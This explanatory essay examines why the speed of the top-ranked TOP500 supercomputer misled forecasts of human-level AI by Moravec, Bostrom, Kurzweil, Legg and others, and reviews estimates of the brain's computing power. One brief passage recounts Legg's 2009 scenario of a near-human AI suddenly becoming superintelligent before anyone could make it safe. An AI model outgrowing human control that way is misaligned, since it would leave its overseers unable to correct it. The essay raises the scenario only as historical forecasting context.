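# Why peak supercomputer speed misled early forecasts of AI progress

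## What supercomputer rankings measure

Between the late 1990s and about 2010, several writers on artificial intelligence used the speed of supercomputers, the very large machines that laboratories build for scientific calculation, to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how many arithmetic operations the human brain performs per second, or how many a computer would need to do the same job. Then they extended the trend in computer speed to find the year when the fastest machine would reach that figure. The fastest machines passed the lower estimates by 2005, but human-level AI did not arrive. AI began to advance quickly in the 2010s, mostly because people used more computing to train neural networks and had new kinds of chips, better algorithms and more data, rather than because supercomputers got faster.

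Figures for the speed of the fastest supercomputer usually come from the TOP500, a ranking published twice a year since 1993. Its headline number measures speed in a precise but fairly narrow sense.

### Speeds and totals

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Working out the bill for 1.5 kilos of apples at 2.40 a kilo and 0.8 kilos of cheese at 11.50 a kilo takes two multiplications and one addition, which is three FLOP.

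FLOP/s means FLOP per second, a measure of speed. If the shopper needs ten seconds for each step, she calculates at 0.1 FLOP/s and has her answer after half a minute. A slow computer that runs for a year can perform more FLOP than a fast one that runs for an hour, just as a slow tap left running long enough can fill a bath with more water than a fast one turned on briefly. People who write about AI often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either the plural of FLOP or FLOP per second.

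Supercomputer speeds are written in large multiples of FLOP/s. A gigaflop/s is a billion FLOP/s (10^9), a teraflop/s is a trillion (10^12), a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion (10^15), and an exaflop/s is a million trillion (10^18).

### The list and its test

Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, began publishing counts of the world's supercomputers in 1986. Within a few years the counts had become less meaningful, because machines of vastly different sizes were all called supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) recounts how Meuer and Erich Strohmaier spent two years trying other measures before settling on a list of 500 machines, ranked by the performance each had actually achieved on a single test. According to the TOP500 website, Strohmaier still compiles the list with Jack Dongarra,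 Horst Simon and Martin Meuer.

Owners and manufacturers choose whether to run the test and submit a result. According to this year's call for entries (TOP500, 2026), the compilers check a random sample by contacting the sites directly, and they exclude any machine assembled mainly to win a high place. A company that rents out its computers has little reason to take part, since a test run takes the machine away from paying work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason the list has large gaps, especially among the machines that AI companies use.

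The test is Linpack, which became a world standard more or less by accident. Linpack was a package of programs for solving linear equations. Its 1979 users' guide included an appendix with timings for 23 common computers, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. Dongarra kept adding machines to the table, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By the early 1990s, no other test had results for so many machines.

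Linpack has the computer solve simultaneous equations by a method familiar from school, but with millions of unknowns. For example, given 2x + y = 7 and x + 3y = 11, subtracting half of the first equation from the second eliminates x and leaves 2.5y = 7.5. So y is 3, and putting that back into the first equation gives x = 2. In Linpack's system, every equation contains every unknown, and the coefficients are random. With n unknowns, the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so doubling n means eight times the work. Entrants may choose n, and they generally pick the largest problem that fits in the machine's memory, because large problems give the best scores.

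A machine's Linpack score is the number of operations given by a standard formula, divided by the time the run took. The operations aren't counted during the run, so the rules forbid methods that reach the same answer in fewer steps. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that the score would otherwise include operations the machine never performed. The rule keeps the comparison between machines fair, but it also means that a better algorithm doesn't change a machine's score. Strohmaier and colleagues accept that their list is no use for studying how algorithms improve.

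The leader in November 2026 was LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, which TOP500 (2026) lists at 2.198 exaflop/s. Its TOP500 entry lists a problem with 37,647,359 unknowns. The coefficients alone would fill about 11 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and by the formula the whole job takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or four and a half hours at the measured speed. The speed of a machine and the total computation in a job are different quantities. ASCI Red, the American machine that led the list in 1997 at 1.338 teraflop/s, could in principle have done the same total, but it would have needed about 840 years and a great deal more memory.

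### Measured speed and theoretical peak

The list also gives each computer's theoretical peak speed, calculated on paper by multiplying the number of operations its chips can complete in one clock tick by the number of ticks per second. The TOP500's own example is an old Intel chip, the Itanium 2, which could complete 4 operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second, for a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (the separate calculating units inside its chips), which tick 1.55 billion times per second. Its official peak of 2.736 exaflop/s works out to 128 operations per core per tick.

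No program ever reaches the peak, which TOP500 likens to a "speed of light" for the machine. Cores sit idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and software rarely keeps all of them busy. LineShine got 80% of its peak on Linpack. Earlier leaders ranged widely:

| Year | Fastest machine on Linpack | Measured speed (teraflop/s) | Theoretical peak (teraflop/s) | Measured as share of peak |
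|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel (Japan) | 0.1245 | 0.236 | 53% |
| 1997 | ASCI Red (US) | 1.338 | 1.830 | 73% |
| 2000 | ASCI White (US) | 4.938 | 11.136 | 44% |
| 2001 | ASCI White (US) | 7.226 | 11.136 | 65% |
| 2002 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 35.61 | 40.83 | 87% |
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L (US) | 280.6 | 367.0 | 76% |
| 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2,198,400 | 2,735,820 | 80% |

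ASCI White's measured speed in the rankings rose by 46% between 2000 and 2001, although it had the same 7,424 processors and the same theoretical peak. The second run used a larger problem, and the engineers had presumably also learned to tune the machine. So even measured speed depends partly on how much effort people put into the run.

TOP500 ranks supercomputers by measured Linpack speed and uses the theoretical peak only to break ties. Strohmaier and colleagues write that when they set up the list, they wanted to keep out "unsubstantiated and often outlandish" estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. Finishing a Linpack run at least shows that a computer can stay up for a few hours, and TOP500's *About* page mentions many new systems that were too unstable to finish one. The same page acknowledges that Linpack makes a machine look faster than other realistic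 programs would, since none of them reaches as large a share of the peak.

In the debate about AI forecasts, "peak supercomputer FLOPs" usually means the measured Linpack score, in FLOP/s, of whichever machine ranks first. "Peak" refers to the top of the list, not to a machine's theoretical peak. Confusing the two would put a reader off by 25% for LineShine and by more than a factor of two for ASCI White in 2000, though even that error is small compared with the disagreements about the brain's computing power.

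### Precision

A speed in FLOP/s also depends on precision, the fixed number of bits (zeros and ones) a computer uses to store each number. Linpack requires 64 bits, which hold about sixteen decimal digits, while 16 bits hold about three. Pilz and colleagues compare this to writing a sum of money as either $15,228,349,053.84 or $15 billion. The shorter version takes less room and is good enough for many purposes.

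Shorter numbers use less memory and need less circuitry to multiply, so a chip designed for them can do many more operations per second. AI work tolerates them well. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers trained their systems mainly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and seemed to be moving to 8 bits by 2025.

A companion test to Linpack, HPL-MxP, lets machines use the shorter number formats for part of the calculation. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, scores 1.809 exaflop/s on the 64-bit test. In June, TOP500 (2026) reported that it reached 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, about nine times as much from the same hardware. LineShine, which has no special circuits for short numbers, came fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.92 exaflop/s, although it is faster than El Capitan on the 64-bit test.

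### Training a network and running it

Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To run a network, a computer multiplies the input by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums to the next layer and repeats this until the last layer produces an answer. Running a simple network that uses each weight once takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition.

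Before a network can be used, it has to be trained, which means finding good values for its weights. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one, calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly. It then repeats this with the next example. Each step takes a few times as much computation as running the network once, and training needs an enormous number of steps, so it takes far more computation in total than a single run of the finished network.

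A computer's speed determines whether it can run a given network fast enough to hold a conversation. Training the network takes a total amount of computation, and whether a computer can supply it depends on both its speed and how long its owners are willing to leave it on that one job. A computer could easily be fast enough to run a network but far too slow to train it. A place at the top of the TOP500 does not imply that anybody has used the machine for either task.

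### Moore's law and a very regular curve

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead, and this forecast, known as Moore's law, held for decades. It is an observation about the industry, not a law of physics, and strictly it concerns how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) fit on a chip. Because smaller transistors could also switch faster, people often said that chip performance doubled every 18 months, which means it grew by a factor of 1.59 each year.

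Strohmaier and colleagues found that until 2008 performance on the TOP500 grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, which means it doubled roughly every thirteen months and rose about a thousandfold in eleven years. Most of this growth came from better chips. The rest came from buyers spending more on bigger machines, and the number of processors in a typical new system rose by 29% a year.

Growth in machine size almost stopped after 2008. A 2015 forecast therefore put the increase in speed over the next eleven years at a factor of about 100, compared with 1,000 under the earlier trend. That forecast was, if anything, a little high for the top-ranked machine. The leader in 2015 ran at 33.9 petaflop/s, and LineShine, the current leader, runs at 2,198, which is 65 times as fast. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever.

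Forecasters writing around 2000 did not know that growth in supercomputer speed would later slow. They had the TOP500 list, a public record that independent experts compiled every six months, using the same test and rules throughout. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the side multiplies the speed by ten, the points lay close to a straight line. TOP500 itself calls the list an "exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance", which was a fair description at the time for performance on the Linpack test. Few other quantities relevant to AI had nearly as regular a history. The list measured how fast a single machine solved linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, but its steady trend seemed to offer a way to predict when AI would advance.

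## The forecasts, their argument and how they turned out

To get from a steady trend in Linpack scores to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster needs several more assumptions. Hardly anyone at the time wrote them out as a list, but the argument behind most of these forecasts goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of X operations per second.
2. The fastest computer in the world will reach X in year Y.
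3. AI researchers will get the use of such a computer soon afterwards.
4. The speed that the computer reaches on its benchmark is speed that an AI program can use.
5. The software will be ready by then, or not long after.

So human-level AI should arrive in year Y or some years later. A forecaster who sets X too low, or who counts on a machine that AI researchers won't get to use, can be exactly right about Y and still learn very little about AI. The TOP500 list helps to assess only the second premise.

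The argument was persuasive because it also explained why AI had disappointed so far. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that the computers of the 1970s had about the processing power of an insect, and that AI researchers had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence with them. If weak hardware had caused the disappointing results, better hardware should lead to better ones.

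### Moravec and the $1,000 machine

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been making such estimates for longer than anyone else discussed here. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how his dates changed. In 1974 he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second, when AI researchers had machines that did 10^6. He thought engineers could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within ten years if a government would spend a few billion dollars on it, as the US had on the Apollo moon programme. No government did, and by the end of the 1970s he was hoping instead for a supercomputer of the kind that nuclear weapons laboratories buy, which he expected to be fast enough in about 20 years.

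Moravec was right about the hardware. ASCI Red, which an American weapons laboratory bought, passed 10^12 operations per second in 1997. But by the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting anyone to give AI researchers a machine like that, and from then on he based his forecasts of human-level AI on computers they could afford. His 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and predicted that a $10,000 computer would match it by 2020 or 2030.

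Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate to 10^14, lowered the price to $1,000, and predicted that machines at that price would reach this speed in the 2020s. He noted that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of it, and that their successors in a decade would be more than fast enough. But he didn't think this mattered for AI: "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when there were already plenty of real humans? He expected supercomputers to remain in use for physics, which had no cheaper substitute. Applying his 10^14 estimate to the date a supercomputer reached that speed therefore ignores his argument about cost.

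Moravec expected software to improve as researchers got faster machines. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The water had covered arithmetic long ago and had now reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. At that rate, he predicted, it would cover the highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, by about 2050.

### Bostrom and his postscripts

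The philosopher Nick Bostrom did use the fastest supercomputer in his forecast. He wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997 and added four postscripts over the next ten years, so the paper shows how one careful forecaster responded as faster hardware became available.

His lower estimate for the brain was Moravec's 10^14. His upper estimate, from a count of neurons and the signals they send, was about 10^17. The fastest computer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 by his figures, so it needed to become 67 times faster to reach the lower estimate, which takes about six doublings. That means six years if speed doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18, and Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008. For the upper estimate he gave 2015 to 2024. (These dates fit his unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, which takes a little over 17 doublings.)

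He warned that AI researchers might not get to use the record-holding machines, and that it could take up to another decade for their own laboratories to have the same capacity.

He was much less sure about software. He expected researchers to copy the brain's basic principles, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012. His dates for the lower estimate would have put all the ingredients in place sometime in the 2010s. He rightly preferred networks that learn to systems that people fill with hand-written facts. But he thought backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, would not scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers still use it to train nearly all of today's leading systems.

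The first postscript, from October 1998, reports that the US Department of Energy had ordered a supercomputer from IBM that would perform 10^13 operations per second in 2000. Bostrom took this as a sign that Moore's law was on schedule or slightly ahead. The finished machine, ASCI White, had a theoretical peak of that speed but ran slower on the Linpack benchmark.

In August 2000 he wrote that hardware seemed to be moving "somewhat faster than expected". IBM was planning a machine, Blue Gene, that would pass 10^15 operations per second in about 2005. To forecast when superintelligence would arrive, he now wanted to track how much computing power a fixed sum such as $100 million would buy, instead of the speed of individual processors. This brought him closer to Moravec, although no AI laboratory of the time could have paid that much.

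Bostrom added a third postscript in October 2005, when Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. He noted that the fastest computer had now exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain, but that "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seems to have occurred". He didn't say which premise he now doubted. He pointed out that a more detailed kind of brain simulation, which a new project called Blue Brain was attempting, would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain, a hundred times his own upper estimate.

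The press was less cautious. That same autumn, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described Blue Gene/L as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without meaning that it was likely. All things considered, he gave it a probability of less than 50%. People who cite him as having predicted it are therefore wrong, though the original abstract made this an easy mistake.

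*When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000), a shorter essay that a journal published in 2003, used the same argument with looser dates. Bostrom predicted that the best supercomputer would reach 10^17 operations per second before 2019, and added a few years for AI researchers to get a machine that fast. He concluded only that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years.

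### Kurzweil and the second exponential

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for early text- and speech-recognition systems, made the argument in his best-seller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers to have it by 2020. He predicted that effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

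In an interview about the book, Ray Kurzweil put the requirement at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, but said that without the right software "we'll just have very fast calculators". He expected the software about fifteen years after the hardware, based on a second exponential trend, in brain scanning, so he never claimed that the 2010 supercomputer would think.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs this step. Kurzweil observed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers quickly turned the new data into working models. He inferred that an understanding of the whole brain would arrive in time for the hardware. AI Impacts objects that he showed only that this understanding was growing fast in some sense. He never measured how much was still missing, so the trend could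 just as well have ended in the 2050s. (His better-known date, 2045 for the "singularity", rests on the total computing power that the world makes each year, not on the top machine.)

Kurzweil's overall record is hard to judge. The science journalist John Rennie complained in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong. Kurzweil had marked 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as "entirely correct". His hardware dates are more precise than most of his other predictions. He has also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029.

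### Copying the brain instead

Some researchers hoped to avoid most of the software problem by copying a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) described how one might scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. This would require knowing how each small part of the brain responds to its neighbours, but not why the whole brain is intelligent.

How fast a computer they would need depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knew. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore gave a range of dates for when $1 million would buy enough speed, one set from the trend in supercomputers and a more cautious set from the trend in ordinary computers:

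| What the model has to include | FLOP/s needed | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron's spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The cells' metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

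*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain's electrical activity is enough. The 2008 entry in its table of the earliest years when $1 million would buy enough computing power looks optimistic. The paper supports that entry by citing Roadrunner, an American supercomputer, at 1.7 petaflop/s, but Roadrunner's measured Linpack score was 1.026 petaflop/s, and it cost far more than $1 million.

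The table also helps explain why forecasters worried so little about the size of X. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that exact numbers aren't necessary, because needing ten times as much computing adds only about five years. Bostrom had made the same point in 1997, when he estimated three to five years for each factor of ten. This is correct as long as the trend continues. At the top machine's pace since 2015, a factor of ten takes about six years, and at its pace since 2022, it takes about thirteen.

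People who worked on or near brain simulation sounded much more confident. Modha (2007), in *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*, quoted his IBM colleague Alfred Zollar as saying that supercomputers would reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2010 and so have "computing capacity that operates at the same speed as the human brain".

Two years later Dharmendra Modha's team simulated a network about as large as a cat's cortex (the outer layer of the brain), with a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections. According to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, they ran it on all of Dawn, a supercomputer at the Livermore weapons laboratory. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* reports that the simulation was extremely slow and couldn't reproduce an animal's behaviour. Modha estimated that simulating a human cortex would take 1,000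 times more computing power. He extended the previous 20 years of growth in supercomputer power and concluded that this would be available in 2019. Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "This is not just possible, it's inevitable."

That same year Henry Markram, director of the Blue Brain project, told a conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", MyJoyOnline reported.

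### Legg's Linpack graph

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relied on the supercomputer ranking more openly than anyone else. In a late-December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the estimated Linpack scores of the fastest computers over fifty years. He predicted about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit".

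He gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, which was unusual at the time. The most likely year (the mode) was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg had also described how AI researchers would get access to the big machines. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, summarised a talk that Legg gave in London in October 2009. Legg suggested that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AI using desktop computers that did 10^15 FLOP/s. Groups with promising results would then get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. The "nightmare" was that an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these supercomputers before anyone knew how to make it safe.

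In the comments on the blog post, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI forecasting, questioned the 90% interval. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI roughly agreed with him, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

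### How the hardware dates turned out

TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007* gives 136.8 teraflop/s for Blue Gene/L in June 2005, the first score above 10^14 flop/s. Roadrunner passed 10^15 in June 2008, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. The leader in TOP500's *June 2011* (2011) was still just short of 10^16, at a little over 8 petaflop/s. Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflop/s, TOP500 reported. Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling*.

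| Forecast | What it predicted about hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | Early, in 32-bit arithmetic: about 2009 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a $1,000 machine in the 2020s | On time, if 16-bit arithmetic counts |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Top machine at 10^14 in 2004–2008 | Right: 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Top machine at 10^17 in 2015–2024 | Right: 2018 |
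| Bostrom, August 2000 | Blue Gene above 10^15 in about 2005 | Three years late, and a different machine |
| Bostrom, 2000 | Top machine at 10^17 before 2019 | Right: June 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer at 10^14 to 10^16 by 2010 | Right for the low end, slightly late for the high end |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The same in a personal computer by 2020 | Wrong for the high end |
| Zollar, 2007 | Top machine at 10^15 by 2010 | Early: 2008 |
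| Legg, 2009 | Top machine at 10^18 by 2020 | Two years late |
| Legg, 2009 | Top machine at 10^20 before 2030 | Very likely wrong |

This is an impressive record for forecasts that reach ten or twenty years ahead. The personal-computer dates are the hardest to judge because so much depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Legg said in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already multiply matrices at about 10^13 FLOP/s, which would mean that Moravec's 1988 forecast came true more than ten years early. Graphics cards that cost about $1,000 now have rated speeds above 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but not in the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack uses.

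Luck also helped Bostrom's forecast of "before 2019". It seems to be based on Blue Gene reaching 10^15 in 2005 and speeds doubling every two years after that. The first machine to reach 10^15 came three years late, but speeds then doubled about every 17 months until 2018, so the two errors cancelled out.

The later, larger forecasts were less accurate because growth at the top of the list slowed. In 2020 the fastest machine was Japan's Fugaku, at 442 petaflop/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2022), less than half of Legg's figure. The record only doubled in the four years after Frontier, and it would have to rise 45-fold from LineShine's present speed in little more than three years to meet Legg's forecast for 2030.

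Sandberg and Bostrom's table shows the same slowdown. For a $1 billion project, they subtract 11.1 years from the dates on the supercomputer trend and 19.1 years from those on the ordinary-computer trend. The supercomputer trend then reaches 10^18 FLOPS in about 2008, and the ordinary-computer trend in about 2023. The fastest machine in 2008 was a thousand times slower. Nobody had spent $1 billion on a single computer, but money alone can hardly explain a gap that large. The later date was very close to when Frontier reached that speed.

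### How the AI dates turned out

As of late 2026, AI systems do better than most people, and often better than specialists, at many kinds of computer work, including programming and mathematical proof. Robots still can't match an ordinary person's general physical skill. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on the definition, so several of the verdicts below are matters of judgement.

| Forecast | What it predicted about AI | Standing in late 2026 |
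|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match people at everything by about 2050 | Open, and looking good |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Neuroscience ready to supply the software by about 2012 | Wrong |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Superintelligence by 2033, with a probability under 50% | Open |
| Bostrom, 2000 | Human-level AI a serious possibility within fifty years | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | Capable software on time, but not from brain scans |
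| Kurzweil, 2005 | Turing test by the end of the 2020s | Likely right; the bet with Kapor runs to 2029 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human brain emulation before 2050, if electrical detail is enough | Open |
| Markram, 2009 | An artificial human brain within ten years | Wrong |
| Modha, 2009 | Simulation of a human cortex by 2019 | Wrong |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, on average 2028 | Close, arguably right |

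In the two tables, accurate hardware forecasts don't always go with accurate AI forecasts. Bostrom's dates for the top machine were excellent, but the AI they seemed to imply for the 2010s didn't come. Legg's AI date was better than Bostrom's, though his hardware dates were worse. Modha and Markram expected to have the brain almost as soon as they had the computer, and they were plainly wrong. Moravec and Kurzweil look good so far. Both put the AI date decades after the first supercomputer passed 10^14, Moravec to allow time for machines to become cheap and Kurzweil to allow time for software.

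It is hard to find a moment when the top machine's speed made a difference. LineShine is about 22,000 times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain and 22 times as fast as Bostrom's upper estimate. OpenAI published its first GPT language model in June 2018, the month Summit passed Bostrom's upper estimate, but Summit played no part in the model's development. Kurzweil has not changed his forecast date. According to the publisher's description of one of his later books, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade.

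### Does a good date vindicate the indicator?

Legg's forecast makes the Linpack curve harder to dismiss. He plotted the curve and named 2025, and in late 2026 one can reasonably argue that he was right to within a year or two. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

But by his own account he had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, so he didn't get the date from the graph. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully in 2009, the mean of his prediction moved to 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s, not because of the hardware data. The post also has no figure for the brain's speed, which he would have needed to turn FLOP/s into a year. He used the graph to argue that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". For those he looked to neuroscience and neural network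 research.

AI progress sped up in the same years that growth in top supercomputer speed slowed and fell behind Legg's forecast. This is further evidence against using that speed to predict AI progress, which should have slowed too if it had depended on the top machine.

The trend in supercomputer speed was also compatible with almost any date for AI. Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg all looked at roughly the same trend, but their dates differ because they allowed different amounts of time for the software, which could not be estimated from the TOP500. Legg's allowance turned out to be about right. He deserves credit for that, and he had thought harder about learning algorithms than most forecasters, but his forecast is one success among many attempts.

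The Linpack curve was still a rough guide to the general direction of computing power for AI. Faster supercomputers and better AI both depended on chips getting cheaper and faster, so a forecaster in 2009 who saw the curve rising was right to expect that AI researchers would have far more computing power in the 2020s. But the forecaster couldn't predict from the curve how much computing power would go to AI, or when.

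Legg's post does contain a better clue, in two sentences after the discussion of supercomputers. Besides the PC with two graphics cards, he mentioned a recent paper in which less powerful versions of those cards trained large deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, around 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. He presented this as another example of the general trend in hardware, then moved on to quantum physics.

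## Estimates of the brain's computing needs

Forecasters had to estimate X, the brain's speed in the first premise, indirectly because the Linpack benchmark can't be run on a brain. Moravec took the computing needed to match a small part of the nervous system, whose job computers could already do, and scaled it up to the whole brain. Bostrom estimated the number of signals that pass between neurons each second and treated them as arithmetic operations. Their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, though this matters less than one might expect. The bigger problem is that both estimates cover only the speed needed to run a finished mind and leave out the computing needed to produce it.

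### Scaling up from the eye

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) started his estimate with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its 100 million neurons turn light into signals on a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second.

Robot vision programs that did a similar job needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections therefore took 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second took a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

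An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, so Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted between them using a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom. The result was about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close enough for this purpose.

Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that efficient programs could imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without following each one, as the vision programs did for the retina.

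Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips handled chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The two players were about equal, as his estimate would predict if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

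The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the brain emulation roadmap with Bostrom, attacked it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a set of comments with Moravec's replies. The retina is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, he argued, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. (Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two factors of ten too small, but by this ratio it is too large.)

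Sandberg's own estimate was higher, at 10^16 instructions per second. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, with each column connected to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. He assumed that each link carries 100 signals per second and that each signal takes one instruction.

Moravec recalls that he had already counted neurons to get 10^13 for his 1988 book, and that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In his reply to Sandberg, he added that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computing per unit of volume rather than per cell. He was also skeptical of counting signals, saying that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

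This is a decent case for using volume, but it doesn't settle whether the retina is typical. Moravec conceded that the retina might be denser in computation than the rest of the brain, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin. His estimate would then be too high. But the rest of the brain might have evolved better designs, since it doesn't have to be transparent, and in that case his estimate would be too low.

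### Counting signals

Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17 and treated as operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal distinguishable from noise.

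The third number now looks far too high. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 signal per second, mainly because firing uses energy. He cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of even 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With Carlsmith's rate and Bostrom's other three numbers, the product is 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15, which removes most of the gap between Bostrom's and Moravec's estimates.

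Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He started with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which at his assumed firing rates pass on 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. One FLOP is enough to add the signal's effect to the receiving neuron, and the higher figures leave room for more complicated chemistry and for learning. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His estimate for computing when each neuron fires fell in the same range.

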